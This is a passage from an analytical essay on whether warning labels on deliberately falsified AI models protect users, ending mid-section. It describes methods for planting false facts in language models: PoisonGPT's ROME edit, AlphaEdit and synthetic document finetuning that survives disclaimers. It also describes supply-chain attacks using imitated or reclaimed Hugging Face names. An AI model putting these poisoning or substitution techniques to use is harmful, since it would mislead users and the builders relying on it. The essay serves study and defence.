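The best argument that a label is enough starts from what it means to assert something. Chisholm and Feehan hold that a speaker asserts a claim only if he thinks the circumstances justify his listener in believing that he accepts it. Saul similarly holds that a person lies only if she takes herself to be in a "warranting context", where speakers vouch for what they say. Carson applies the same idea to two hardened negotiators. Each expects the other to misstate his final price, so neither vouches for the number he gives, and neither lies. The psychologist Aldert Vrij's definition of lying covers only attempts to create a false belief "without forewarning".

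A full label warns users in advance that the model's output is false. A researcher who writes "this model gives a false dose" is making a true assertion, and is showing the false dose without asserting it. Similarly, a museum that marks a helmet as a replica deceives nobody. If a thief scrapes off the mark and sells the helmet as an antique, the thief commits the fraud. The researcher can say the same of anyone who removes the model card.

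This defence works only if the label identifies the statements its author doesn't vouch for. If any warning were enough, a swindler could hand out cards reading "I sometimes say false things" and then claim that he never asserted anything. Carson similarly objected that Chisholm and Feehan's definition of lying makes it impossible for a notorious liar to lie to people he knows distrust him.

The comparison with novels and replicas also fails after the first download. A novel is labelled on its cover and usually reads like fiction, and a careful museum stamps the mark into the replica itself. The warning about a modified model is in a separate text file, and the false dose on the student's screen looks exactly like the true ones. Roy Sorensen, another philosopher whom Mahon discusses, says that a statement counts as an assertion if someone with access to nothing else might believe it, and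 the student has access only to the model's answers.

Calling something fiction does not always excuse its author. Mahon describes a novelist who wants readers to take the book for a true story in disguise. On the traditional definition of lying, the novelist is lying even if the cover says the book is fiction, because he intends readers to believe the story. Similarly, a full label would not excuse a researcher who posted it as a formality, hoping that builders would skip it so that he could report how many did.

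The argument from assertion shows that the ordinary researcher, who hopes people will read the card, has not lied to anyone. He also hasn't set out to deceive the student, but he may still owe her something. Someone who leaves a clearly labelled jar of rat poison in a shared kitchen has not deceived a housemate who can't read the label, but the housemate still has good reason to complain.

### How consumer law treats labels and fine print

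Advertising regulators have had to decide for decades when a true statement in one place makes up for a false impression in another. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a national ban on deceptive business practices. Under its Policy Statement on Deception (FTC, 1983), a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do.

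The FTC's test differs from the philosophers' definitions in two ways that would matter to an uploader. A practice only has to be likely to mislead, so it can be deceptive even if it has misled no one so far. The test also does not require an intention to deceive. The FTC does not hold a company liable for every silly misunderstanding, and gives the example of a buyer who thinks that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But a practice that misleads a significant minority of reasonable people is deceptive even if most of them understand it correctly.

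The FTC judges an advertisement by the "net impression" it leaves. Accurate text further down may not rescue a false headline, because reasonable people may glance only at the headline. A note in the FTC's 1983 statement quotes an older rule on cigarettes: "dishonest advertising is not cured or excused by honest labeling". In a case against Litton Industries, the headline misdescribed which service agencies a survey had covered. The FTC held that it was inadequate to disclose in fine print that the survey had included only "Litton authorized" agencies. In an earlier case, against Giant Food, it agreed with an examiner's finding that very few readers would take the trouble to read the fine print. The 1983 statement also says that a seller who makes first contact through deception may break the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying.

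On a model repository, the nearest thing to a headline is the account and model name, which is all a developer's code needs to fetch the model. The model card is hardly fine print to someone who visits the page, since it may be the longest text there, but someone who fetches the model by name doesn't see it. An imitated name is therefore hard to defend under this approach, because the false claim is in the name and only people who visit the page see the correction.

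The FTC does accept some disclosures. In a case about a prize contest, it found that the body of the advertisement corrected a possibly misleading headline, because nobody could enter without reading the text. It also accepted another piece of Litton's fine print, which disclosed a point of limited relevance. A federal appeals court once overruled the agency for holding that no wording could fix the slogan "Instant Tax Refund". The FTC also considers the audience, so it judges a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. On these principles, a full label would do rather well on a model that only specialists are likely to download, but badly on one with an appealing name and a general audience.

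The agency has since applied its approach to the internet, in guidance on online disclosures that it published in May 2000 and replaced in March 2013 (Alston & Bird, 2022). According to Winston & Strawn's *FTC Revises Online Advertising Disclosure Guidelines* (2013), under the newer version an advertiser must clearly and conspicuously disclose any information without which a claim would mislead, but a disclosure cannot cure a false claim. A disclosure can therefore qualify a claim but not contradict it. "This copy of GPT-J has one altered fact" would qualify the claim that a file is GPT-J, while "this is not the real EleutherAI" contradicts what is conveyed by an account name that imitates EleutherAI's.

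In 2022 FTC staff set out to revise the guidance again. IAPP's *FTC updating guidance on digital advertising, seeks public comment* reports that the agency said some companies were wrongly citing the guidance to justify misleading practices. The FTC (2016) had already restated the 1983 test in a policy on advertisements that look like something else, such as news articles. The law firm Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026) suggests asking whether the disclosure is "unavoidable" and whether the required information could go into the claim itself. For a modified model, including it there would mean disclosing the falsehood in the model's name.

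The FTC has come closest to addressing altered models in a July 2026 proposal, its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which concerns companies that steer their AI products towards undisclosed aims. The FTC (2026) announced it, following an order from President Trump, as a response to companies that distort their systems' outputs for ideological ends. Much of the proposal attacks a Colorado law against discriminatory AI, but its account of deception applies more generally. As Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains, the FTC assumes that people expect accurate answers from an AI system unless told otherwise. A model's ordinary mistakes do not violate that expectation, but a deliberate decision to put another aim ahead of accuracy can.

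A company could still do this openly, but the proposal sets a high standard for the disclosure. National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026) quotes the requirement that the disclosure "clearly and conspicuously dispel the notion" that the system aims for the best possible answer. A disclosure buried in the terms of service would not count, and one shown once and then moved to the fine print probably wouldn't either. The more the design would surprise users, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure has to be. A deliberately wrong dose in a study aid would greatly surprise a pharmacy student, so by this standard she would need to see a warning on her own screen more than once.

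The law firm ZwillGen argues that the proposal's test, which asks whether a company designed a system "to intentionally produce a worse output", assumes a nonexistent external standard of the best output. In their *Comments* (2026), the American digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that developers make choices at every stage of training, so there is no "unaltered" model to compare a product with. They also argue that the government would be compelling speech by requiring disclaimers, and compare the policy to ordering newspapers to carry notices about their bias.

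These are good objections to a federal agency judging whether a chatbot is fair about politics, but they apply much less to a dose that was deliberately falsified. The researcher who doubled the dose knew the correct one and could compare his model with the original. The three groups accept that individual facts in a model's output can be accurate or inaccurate, and that the FTC may pursue specific false statements that cause commercial injury. Their free-speech argument is about what the government may require of a developer, not what a researcher ought to tell people.

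These documents apply only by analogy, since none of them rules on research models. Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Comment On AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) also notes that the proposal would not by itself create new legal obligations. The ban covers practices "in or affecting commerce", and an academic who gives away a labelled model isn't selling anything. A company that releases a doctored model to advertise its own product is closer to what the law covers. The builder who charges students for a study aid after reading that its doses are wrong is closest. Under the 1983 statement, offering a product for sale implies that it is fit for its purpose, and a seller who fails to disclose that it is unfit commits a deceptive omission.

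## Whether the warning travels with the model

A model's warning label and its weights are separate files, so a person or program has to transfer the label each time the weights are transferred. Otherwise, a developer who builds a study aid on the model can sell it with false doses without ever having seen the warning about them.

### How a warning gets lost

The warning can first get lost when the builder downloads the model by name. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, one line of code makes the company's Transformers library fetch the weights and a small configuration file, so she never has to see the README.

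Sometimes the library also arranges a new copy of the weights. An older file format called pickle can hide malicious code, so Hugging Face encourages a newer one called safetensors, which can't. Hugging Face's *Make using safetensors files automated* describes a change to the library for builders who request safetensors when a model's page doesn't offer it. The library looks for a converted copy that somebody has proposed adding to the page, and loads that. If there is none, it requests a conversion, waits for it to finish and loads the result. A builder can therefore create and run a new copy of a deliberately modified model without anyone looking at the page, and without being prompted to read the original card that is still there.

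People who convert or compress a model often post the result on a new page and write their own card, so a warning reaches the new page only if they choose to include it. GPT-J, the model that Mithril edited, has several such copies. The README on one version of the original page is 10 kilobytes, compared with 4.81 kilobytes for hivemind's *gpt-j-6B-8bit*, a compressed copy, and 1.05 kilobytes for a copy that Hugging Face lists under the account OWG. The README for ainize's *gpt-j-6B-float16*, another compressed copy, is 99 bytes, which is still enough for a warning such as "This model gives false doses of paracetamol. Do not use it".

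A model can also move to another company's catalogue. Microsoft's catalogue has a page for a GPT-J derivative, Hugging Face's *tehvenom-gpt-j-pyg-ppo-6b* (2023), with a short description and a sample request. The page refers readers to the card on Hugging Face for the model's limitations and biases. A builder can copy the sample request without opening the card, and so miss any warning there.

The last loss is in the application, where the student sees a chat window and no card.

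### The edited model under Mithril's own name

The PoisonGPT blog post now directs people who want to test the model to the copy under Mithril Security's own account, and the post's sample code loads that copy.

The copy on the page with the honest account name has no model card. Hugging Face's file list from March 2026 shows 24.2 gigabytes of weights and configuration files, and no README. The page's history contains two changes, both from 2 July 2023, which created the folder and uploaded the model. Mithril never put a warning on this page, so none was removed. The page with the misleading account name had a partial label.

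In April 2026 the edited copy of GPT-J was still on Mithril Security's list of models, with 13 downloads and two likes. It is called "gpt-j-6B", which gives no hint of a problem, unlike the name of another model on the list, "falcon-7b-backdoor". Visitors can see that a security company uploaded it, but they have to find the blog post or ask the model about the moon landing to learn that it names Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon.

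In early 2025 an automated account called SFconvertbot proposed adding a safetensors version. Hugging Face's file list for the proposed version shows three new weights files and, again, no README. Mithril had not accepted the proposal by March 2026, but that may matter little. According to the bot's standard text, as in Hugging Face's *Adding `safetensors` variant of this model*, the demonstration box on a model's page will run the converted file even if the owner never accepts it. The text also describes the new file as equivalent to the old one but "safe in the sense that no arbitrary code can be put into it". That is accurate, but a planted falsehood is stored in the weights, not in code, so the conversion preserves it.

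The company made this model to warn the public about undisclosed edits, but has left it online for almost three years without a note disclosing the edit. The model is wrong about the moon landing and has been downloaded thirteen times, so it will not hurt many people.

### What researchers have measured

One careless page doesn't show how common the problem is. Several research teams have counted model cards across Hugging Face, but they were studying documentation in general, not warnings about deliberate flaws.

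Laufer and colleagues found a model card for about two-thirds of all models and for almost every model with a known parent or derivative. But they counted even very short cards, the shortest of which had 11 characters.

Cards also get shorter from parent to derivative. Where both had cards, the derivative's was about half as long on average, a drop of roughly 5,000 characters. A few enormous cards distort these averages (the longest had 18 million characters), so the typical drop may be smaller. About 30% of derivatives had cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically", which Laufer and colleagues attribute to the software people use for further training. Such software would repeat a parent's warning only if its makers had designed it to look for one.

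The closest available measure of lost warnings comes from the same team's work on licences, the terms under which people may use a model. They compared 320,065 pairs of parent and derivative models and found a different licence in 14.98% of them. Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. When the licence on a Gemma derivative changed, it most often changed to Apache 2.0 or MIT, two standard licences without that requirement. So even a notice with legal force can be dropped. The other 85% of pairs kept the same licence, but I expect warnings to survive less often, because a program can easily copy a licence from its standard field, while a warning is a sentence somewhere in a page of text.

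The most popular models are better documented. Nearly all of the 500 that Chae and colleagues examined in January 2026 had a card, but only 21.2% had a use policy, which lists what people may not do with the model. Alibaba has published a use policy for Qwen, but Chae and colleagues didn't count it because neither the cards nor the licences mention it. Qwen made up 19.2% of the sample, so for almost a fifth of these models the developer had written a policy but not attached it. Within the 500, a model's popularity barely predicted how thorough its documentation was, and the developer's habits mattered much more.

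A builder with hundreds of candidate models might use software to read the cards. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran a program on the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The program turns each model's page into a bill of materials, a structured list of the model's parts and properties that other programs can read. It found technical limitations for 16.74% of the models and a safety assessment for 9.76%. It produced a description that was more than placeholder text for only 211 models, or 0.22%.

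These figures reflect the program's limits as much as the cards' contents. The program found no intended use for any of the 97,940 models, although many cards describe one. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found that about 60% described uses the model was not meant for. They also found that the cards and some documents from leading AI companies used 947 different section names between them, including 97 for information about usage. This variety makes warnings hard for software to find, because a program that looks only under "Limitations" will miss a warning under "Notes".

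Erfan and colleagues found that the program extracted limitations for 49.04% of models whose pages cited a paper and named a dataset, but for 7.16% of models whose pages did neither. This bears on copies because a research group's own page will often include both, while the page for a stranger's compressed copy may well include neither.

If a copy's card has no warning, a careful builder can check the parent's card if she can identify the parent. Lu, Qian and Jin (2026), in *Visible but Not Yet Curatable*, searched Hugging Face in May 2026 for small, compressed and adapted models and collected 191,375 pages. Of these, 53.5% had a field naming the parent model. Some of the rest were original models with no parent to name, so the share for derivatives is higher. When a derivative's page lacks this field, the builder has to guess the parent from the model's name or the page's text.

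None of these studies followed a particular warning from a model to its copies. Somebody could do so with the dataset that Laufer and colleagues published, by picking models whose cards admit a deliberate flaw, finding their derivatives and counting how many of the derivatives' cards repeat the admission. That count would probably overstate how often warnings are passed on, because it would miss copies that don't name their parent, and a person who leaves out the parent's name may leave out its warning too.

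### A worked estimate

Without that count, a rough calculation can still show how losses at each step combine:

Share of end users warned = P(card exists) × P(warning kept) × P(builder reads it) × P(builder passes it on)

Each P is the probability of passing one step, given that the earlier steps were passed. P(warning kept), for example, is the chance that a copy's card still has the warning, given that the copy has a card. The formula assumes that every application has the same number of users.

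| Step | Cautious case | Favourable case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card exists | 0.67 | 0.996 | Measured by Laufer and colleagues (cautious) and Chae and colleagues (favourable), for models in general |
| Warning kept | 0.50 | 0.85 | Assumed; 0.85 borrows the share of derivatives that kept their parent's licence |
| Builder reads it | 0.50 | 0.80 | Assumed |
| Builder passes it on | 0.10 | 0.30 | Assumed |
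| **End users warned** | **1.7%** | **20%** | Product of the four |

Even in the favourable case, four out of five end users are not warned, and repeated copying makes this worse. If the weights are copied three times and each copy has a 0.50 chance of keeping the warning, the chance that it survives all three is 0.125, and the cautious estimate of the share of users warned falls from 1.7% to 0.4%. Mithril's surviving copy has no model card, so the estimate for it is zero.

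But the share of users warned understates what a label does, because a builder who reads it and picks another model protects her users without telling them anything. Suppose 1,000 builders each download a copy, and apply the cautious numbers. About 670 copies have a card, 335 of those cards still have the warning, and 168 builders read it. Seventeen of them use the model and warn their users. If the other 151 all drop the model, the label has protected the users of 168 applications, or 17% of the 1,000, which is ten times the share it warned. In the favourable case it protects 68%. Both figures are upper limits, since they assume every builder who reads the warning acts on it.

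Based on the same numbers, effort would probably help most if it went into keeping the warning on every existing card or getting every builder to read it. Either change would raise the protected share from 17% to about a third, while giving every copy a card would raise it to 25%.

### Why a card cannot vouch for itself

The estimate assumes that any model card accurately describes the weights beside it, but anyone can copy a card and put it next to a different file.

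In May 2026, attackers uploaded an imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model to Hugging Face. The security company HiddenLayer described the case in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The attackers copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's real documentation, but changed the instructions to tell visitors to download the folder and run a file in it. On a Windows computer, that file fetched a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. Because the harmful instruction was in the card, even Windows users who read the card carefully would infect their computers by following it.

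The page also reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer believes the attackers almost certainly inflated these numbers, because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the page had usernames that followed one of two machine-generated patterns. Hugging Face removed the page after HiddenLayer reported it.

This attack used malicious code rather than false answers, but the same trick would work on the paracetamol model. Someone who wanted to spread the false dose could upload the researcher's weights to a new page and replace his label with the original developer's model card, which would make the page better documented than most on the site.

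An account name is not much more reliable evidence than a model card. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when an organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the name. Suppose a company called DentalAI publishes a model that finds cavities in dental images, and later deletes its account. Software that loads the model by name stops working, so its users notice. If an attacker then registers "DentalAI" and uploads his own model under the old model's name, the software starts working again with the attacker's version.

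If another company bought DentalAI and took over its models before the account closed, users may notice nothing, because Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one. Once an attacker registers the old name, the redirection stops and the same request returns the attacker's model. A builder who read the model card and approved the model in January could be running different weights in June without having changed her code.

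The same substitution could happen with research models. If a laboratory closes its account, the names of its labelled models remain in papers and scripts, and a stranger could upload unlabelled versions under those names.

### Whether serious builders check

One reply is that serious builders find out who made a medical model, read its documentation and test it before using it, so the warning reaches the people whose products matter.

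Google and Microsoft both run catalogues from which customers can deploy Hugging Face models. In each catalogue, Unit 42 found several models whose original accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered one abandoned name from each catalogue and uploaded a model under each name, containing code that would connect back to their servers. When they deployed these models through the catalogues, the code ran and gave them access to the machines hosting the models, though in Google's case only to a container with limited reach. Google had marked its models as verified, by which it meant that they would run on its service. Unit 42 also found thousands of open-source projects, some well known, that referred to models by names anyone could claim.

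This is good evidence that large companies with security teams can miss this kind of problem. It is weaker evidence about how often builders check, because Unit 42 went looking for failures and did not count the companies that had none. Google responded well after Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025. It began scanning daily for models whose accounts had disappeared, and it now blocks customers from deploying them.

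Builders can also easily guard against substitution. They can add a version code to the line that loads the model, so that the software always fetches the same files, or they can keep their own copy after checking it. Unit 42 recommends both. But fixing the version only guarantees that the file stays the same, so a builder who did this with Mithril's copy would keep loading a model that names Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon.

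Checking the source would probably have protected her, because she would have seen a famous model on a security company's page with no model card, wondered why, and found the blog post within minutes. The reply is right about builders like her, whose users were never in much danger. The students at risk are those whose study aid was built by someone who copied a model's name from an old script.

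## Whether people and AI systems heed a warning they meet

The estimate of how many users a label protects was based on the assumption that every builder who reads a warning acts on it. Psychologists have tested assumptions like this for decades in experiments with news stories, videos and web browsers. None of the studies described here used a model card, so their results apply to builders only by analogy.

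### How much a warning changes what people believe

Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010), in *Explicit Warnings Reduce but Do Not Eliminate the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, gave people a news report about a minibus accident. The report first said that the passengers were elderly and later corrected this. Even readers who remembered the correction often still reasoned as though the passengers were frail, for example when explaining why they had struggled to get out of the bus.

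Some readers had seen a warning beforehand. A general warning that the media don't always check facts before publishing helped only a little. A specific warning, which explained that people keep relying on information they know is wrong, helped more. The specific warning worked better still when the report also replaced the false detail with a true one, but the false detail kept some of its influence. On a model card, the general warning would be something like "may give false answers", and the replacement would be the true dose of paracetamol printed beside the false one.

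Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky found much the same with video in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*. Participants watched a fake video in which someone appears to confess to a crime or other wrongdoing. A warning that the video was fake reduced its effect, but many people, including some who said they believed the warning, still relied on the confession when they judged whether the person was guilty.

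These two studies tested for influence that remained after a warning, which makes warnings seem weaker than they are. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-Checker Warning Labels Are Effective Even for Those Who Distrust Fact-Checkers*, pooled 21 experiments in which 14,133 people judged true and false news posts. Labels on the false posts reduced belief in them by 27.6% and sharing by 24.7%. Among the people who trusted fact-checkers least, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%.

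A label's effect depends heavily on its wording. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made*, tested headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline "AI-generated" made people rate it as less accurate, whether or not it was true. Labelling it "false" lowered their ratings about three times as much.

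*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants saw a label saying an expert AI had written it, some saw one saying a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of those who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but it had no significant effect on how much the message persuaded them.

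This is less alarming than it sounds, because an AI can write an accurate message, and knowing that an AI wrote it gives a reader little reason to reject it. Mithril's notice on PoisonGPT had the same weakness because it corrected only the account name. A label that fully discloses the modification is much closer to the fact-checkers' "false" label.

A builder also has an easier task than most of these participants, because she only has to choose another file, while they had to stop believing something they had just read or watched. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013) recorded choices like hers in ordinary use, covering more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. People ignored fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malicious software and fake login pages. However, Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of the warnings about a website's security certificate, compared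 with 33.0% in Firefox. Certificate warnings are often false alarms, so people who see many of them have good reason to stop reading them.

Browser warnings also block the page until the user decides what to do. Because a model card doesn't interrupt the builder in this way, builders would probably heed its warning at a lower rate than the best of these figures. How much lower may depend on how many empty warnings they have already seen on other cards.

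The minibus experiment better matches the student's situation, because she learns the wrong dose first and may hear about the label only afterwards, if at all. Ecker and colleagues' results suggest that a late warning would help her, especially if it included the right dose, but that she might still partly rely on the wrong one.

### What giving a warning does to the person who gives it

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked students to guess the value of the coins in several jars. Each student saw the jars only briefly and had an adviser who had taken a better look. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high.

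The advisers who were paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average, and their guessers guessed about $14. When advisers were paid for high guesses and the guessers didn't know about the payment, the averages were about $20 and $17. When the guessers did know, the averages were about $24 and $18. The guessers made some allowance for the exaggeration, but too little, so the disclosure that was supposed to protect them raised their guesses further.

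Cain and colleagues offered two explanations. Advisers who had disclosed the payment may have felt freer to exaggerate because they had given fair warning. They may also have exaggerated more to make up for how much they expected people to discount their advice.

The second motive hardly applies to a researcher who publishes a model organism, since he gains nothing if a student believes the false dose. The first might apply, because after writing a careful card he could feel entitled to plant a false dose even when a false opening date for a bridge would have served his experiment as well. These experiments can't show whether AI researchers behave like this, and some evidence points the other way. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, found that having to disclose a conflict of interest made advisers more likely to turn it down when they could. A researcher is more like these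 advisers because he chooses his own falsehood. He may well pick something milder if he has to write "this model recommends double the safe dose" on a public page.

### Bixonimania

Chatbots also take in text that carries warnings, and people often cite a fake disease, bixonimania, as proof that chatbots ignore those warnings. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented the disease in early 2024. Too much blue light from screens supposedly caused it, leaving people with sore, discoloured eyelids.

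In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explained that few of the medical and psychology students she taught knew where a chatbot's information comes from, and that she wanted a case they could follow from a stray mention online to a full-blown disease. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team published two blog posts and uploaded two papers to a preprint server, a site where scientists post work that hasn't been peer-reviewed.

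The papers were labelled as fake about as clearly as they could be. One contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up" and described its 50 patients as made up too. The lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser". The papers included thanks to colleagues aboard the Starship Enterprise and listed the Sideshow Bob Foundation, named after a villain in *The Simpsons*, as a funder. The disease's name was also a clue for doctors. Osmanovic Thunström said in the Greek press article *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (To Vima, 2026) that nobody would call an eye condition a "mania".

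Several chatbots nevertheless described bixonimania as a real disease. In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light and recommended seeing an eye doctor, and OpenAI's ChatGPT told people whether their symptoms matched it. According to Smithsonian magazine, some of these answers were responses to questions that named the disease. When Osmanovic Thunström gave only symptoms, a chatbot first suggested pink eye and allergies. It suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned that she was thinking of buying blue-light glasses.

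Copilot can't have ignored the warnings in the two papers on the invented disease, because it gave its answer before either was online. To Vima dates Copilot's reply to 13 April 2024, while Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* dates the first paper to 26 April. The second followed on 6 May. Copilot presumably relied on the blog posts, the first of which had been up since the middle of March. The usual account, that the chatbots read the papers and missed the jokes, therefore doesn't fit the earliest answer. Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real*, for example, says the chatbots repeated the disease within weeks of the two papers appearing. The other chatbots' replies also date from April, when the first paper was available for only the last few days of the month.

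Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that the chatbots also picked up the papers. This surprised her because she had expected some kind of filter to keep preprints out of medical answers. Her account is better evidence than the Copilot reply, though it doesn't show which information came from the papers and which from the blogs. An answer that repeated a detail found only in the papers would show that the chatbot had drawn on them.

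Whether a chatbot can heed a warning also depends on how it got the text. Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment around Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages that many companies use to train their models. But Copilot more likely found the posts by searching the web while composing its reply, because it was part of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and four weeks is a very short time for a blog post to enter an archive, go through training and come out in a released product. A chatbot that searches can in principle take account of a warning if the extract it retrieves includes it, whereas a model trained on the page no longer has the page to refer to.

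People did no better with the papers. The peer-reviewed journal Cureus published a study of dark circles around the eyes that cited one of them and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. The journal retracted the study on 30 March 2026, about a week before Nature reported the experiment. Smithsonian magazine concludes that scientists who cited the papers hadn't read them, which seems right, since the acknowledgements make the disease hard to believe in. If so, they never saw the warning. The citing study then presented the disease without the jokes or the admission, much as a copied model can lose its model card. Osmanovic Thunström thinks this made the chatbots treat bixonimania as more real than before.

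She said her team had talked to physicians, patients and anyone else who might help them make the experiment as harmless as possible. Choosing a mild complaint did limit the damage, because the advice quoted in press accounts is to see an eye doctor, which is reasonable for someone with sore eyelids. A separate objection is that the people who received the false diagnosis had not agreed to take part.

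The chatbots' answers had changed by the spring of 2026. Straight Arrow News, citing Nature, reported that ChatGPT in March called bixonimania probably a made-up or fringe disease, while the search tool Perplexity still called it an emerging disease. After Nature's article appeared, several chatbots began giving corrected answers. Google told reporters that the earlier replies came from older models, and OpenAI said that its current models were safer and more accurate on health. Both claims may be true, but by then a web search for the word also returned news articles about a hoax, so a chatbot could give a corrected answer without relying on a sentence in the methods section of a preprint.

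### How Slocum and colleagues trained a model on false facts

The bixonimania case can't show what a warning does in training, because nobody outside the AI companies knows which pages their models trained on. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) controlled the training and planted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights.

For each false fact, the researchers began with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it is true. If the fact was that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, the description also gave background and reasons. An AI model then planned, wrote and revised documents set in that world, such as textbook passages, news articles and academic papers. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and cost roughly $80 per fact. The researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages,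 because a model trained only on the invented documents tends to bring up the subject in unrelated conversations. They then trained Llama on the mixture, a method they call synthetic document finetuning.

They compared it with two methods that take less compute. One was a system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the conversation. They had Claude, Anthropic's model, write 20 persuasive prompts for each fact and used the best one. The other was AlphaEdit, a newer method from the same family as ROME, the method Mithril used for PoisonGPT.

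To find out whether a model had absorbed a fact or was only repeating it, Slocum and colleagues measured what they call belief depth, which has three parts.

- **Generality** is whether the model uses the fact when nobody mentions it. They asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven, to describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run.
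- **Robustness** is whether the model keeps to the fact under pressure. They told it that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text based on the false fact, and had another AI argue against the fact over four turns of conversation.
- **Internal representation** is whether the fact looks true inside the model. They used a probe, which is a simple classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones by the numbers inside the model as it processes them. If a probe still sorts the planted claim as false, Anthropic explains, the model may in some sense "know" the truth even though its answers don't express it.

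AlphaEdit did badly on all three. It often inserted one aspect of a fact without connecting it to anything else, and repeating the edit with more rewordings didn't reliably help. This agrees with the chained-question tests of ROME, in which GPT-J could repeat a new fact but rarely use it to answer further questions.

System prompts worked well at first. The models used the false fact in related tasks, and it passed the standard probe, but they often gave it up when challenged.

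Models trained on the invented documents used the false fact in related tasks and stuck to it when challenged. In the debates, they often argued that the other AI was wrong and quoted details from the invented world. The planted belief carried over into Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although every document was in English. Extra time to reason barely weakened it. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B changed sides partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

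The method worked less well on facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. A stricter probe, which the researchers trained partly on planted facts, also detected most of the falsehoods. It missed only the more plausible ones, namely all the events set after the model's original training data ended and three of the five set before.

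A builder who has read a model card and wants to use the model anyway might try to pass the warning on to the model, with an instruction such as "your training included false information, so answer from first principles". Slocum and colleagues used almost exactly that instruction, and it lowered belief in the planted facts only slightly. Their instruction didn't say which fact was false. A full label would let the builder name the false fact and give the correct dose, which might work better for direct questions about the dose. But the AI opponent in the debates did name the errors, and the models mostly did not concede.

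### A disclaimer on every document

Slocum and colleagues then tested whether a model still comes to believe a false fact when every document that teaches it is labelled as false. They put a disclaimer at the top of each training document. The short version described the text as a synthetic document inserted into training data to make models believe something false. The long version also summarised the invented world and identified which parts were untrue, which makes it a full label.

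The outcome depended on how plausible the fact was.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Effect of the disclaimers on belief |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Little or none |
| Recent event that the training data contradict | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Little or none |
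| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Little or none |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Weaker belief |

When the researchers showed the model the documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, it easily found the disclaimer and recognised the text as false, so the disclaimers weren't too subtle for it to detect. Even without a disclaimer, the original Llama rated many of the documents as obviously machine-made, but it still absorbed their contents.

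More conspicuous wording made no difference. One version announced that the text was a fake document from "Makebelievistan", and belief in the plausible facts did not change. The researchers also turned the documents into conversations between a user and an assistant, with the notice at the start of either the question or the answer. Again, the notice reduced belief in only the most implausible facts.

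Teaching a model about synthetic document finetuning didn't protect it from the technique either. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 rewordings of a blog post explaining the technique, then used the technique to plant facts in the model. The model believed those facts as firmly as it had without the blog-post training.

The researchers did prevent the belief by training the model on conversations that each began with an instruction saying that a set of facts was false and that the model must pretend they were true. When they removed the instruction and asked ordinary questions, the model no longer gave the false answers. Putting the same instruction at the top of documents, instead of conversations, substantially weakened the beliefs but did not eliminate them.

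Slocum and colleagues suggest that a model told to pretend learns the falsehood as part of a role, without changing how it ordinarily answers. But the instruction contained the whole invented story, so the model may have produced the false answers by copying from it, which would have reduced how much training needed to change the weights. Copying can't be the full explanation, because the long disclaimer also summarised the story and the model still came to believe the plausible facts.

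### Why training on a warning differs from reading one

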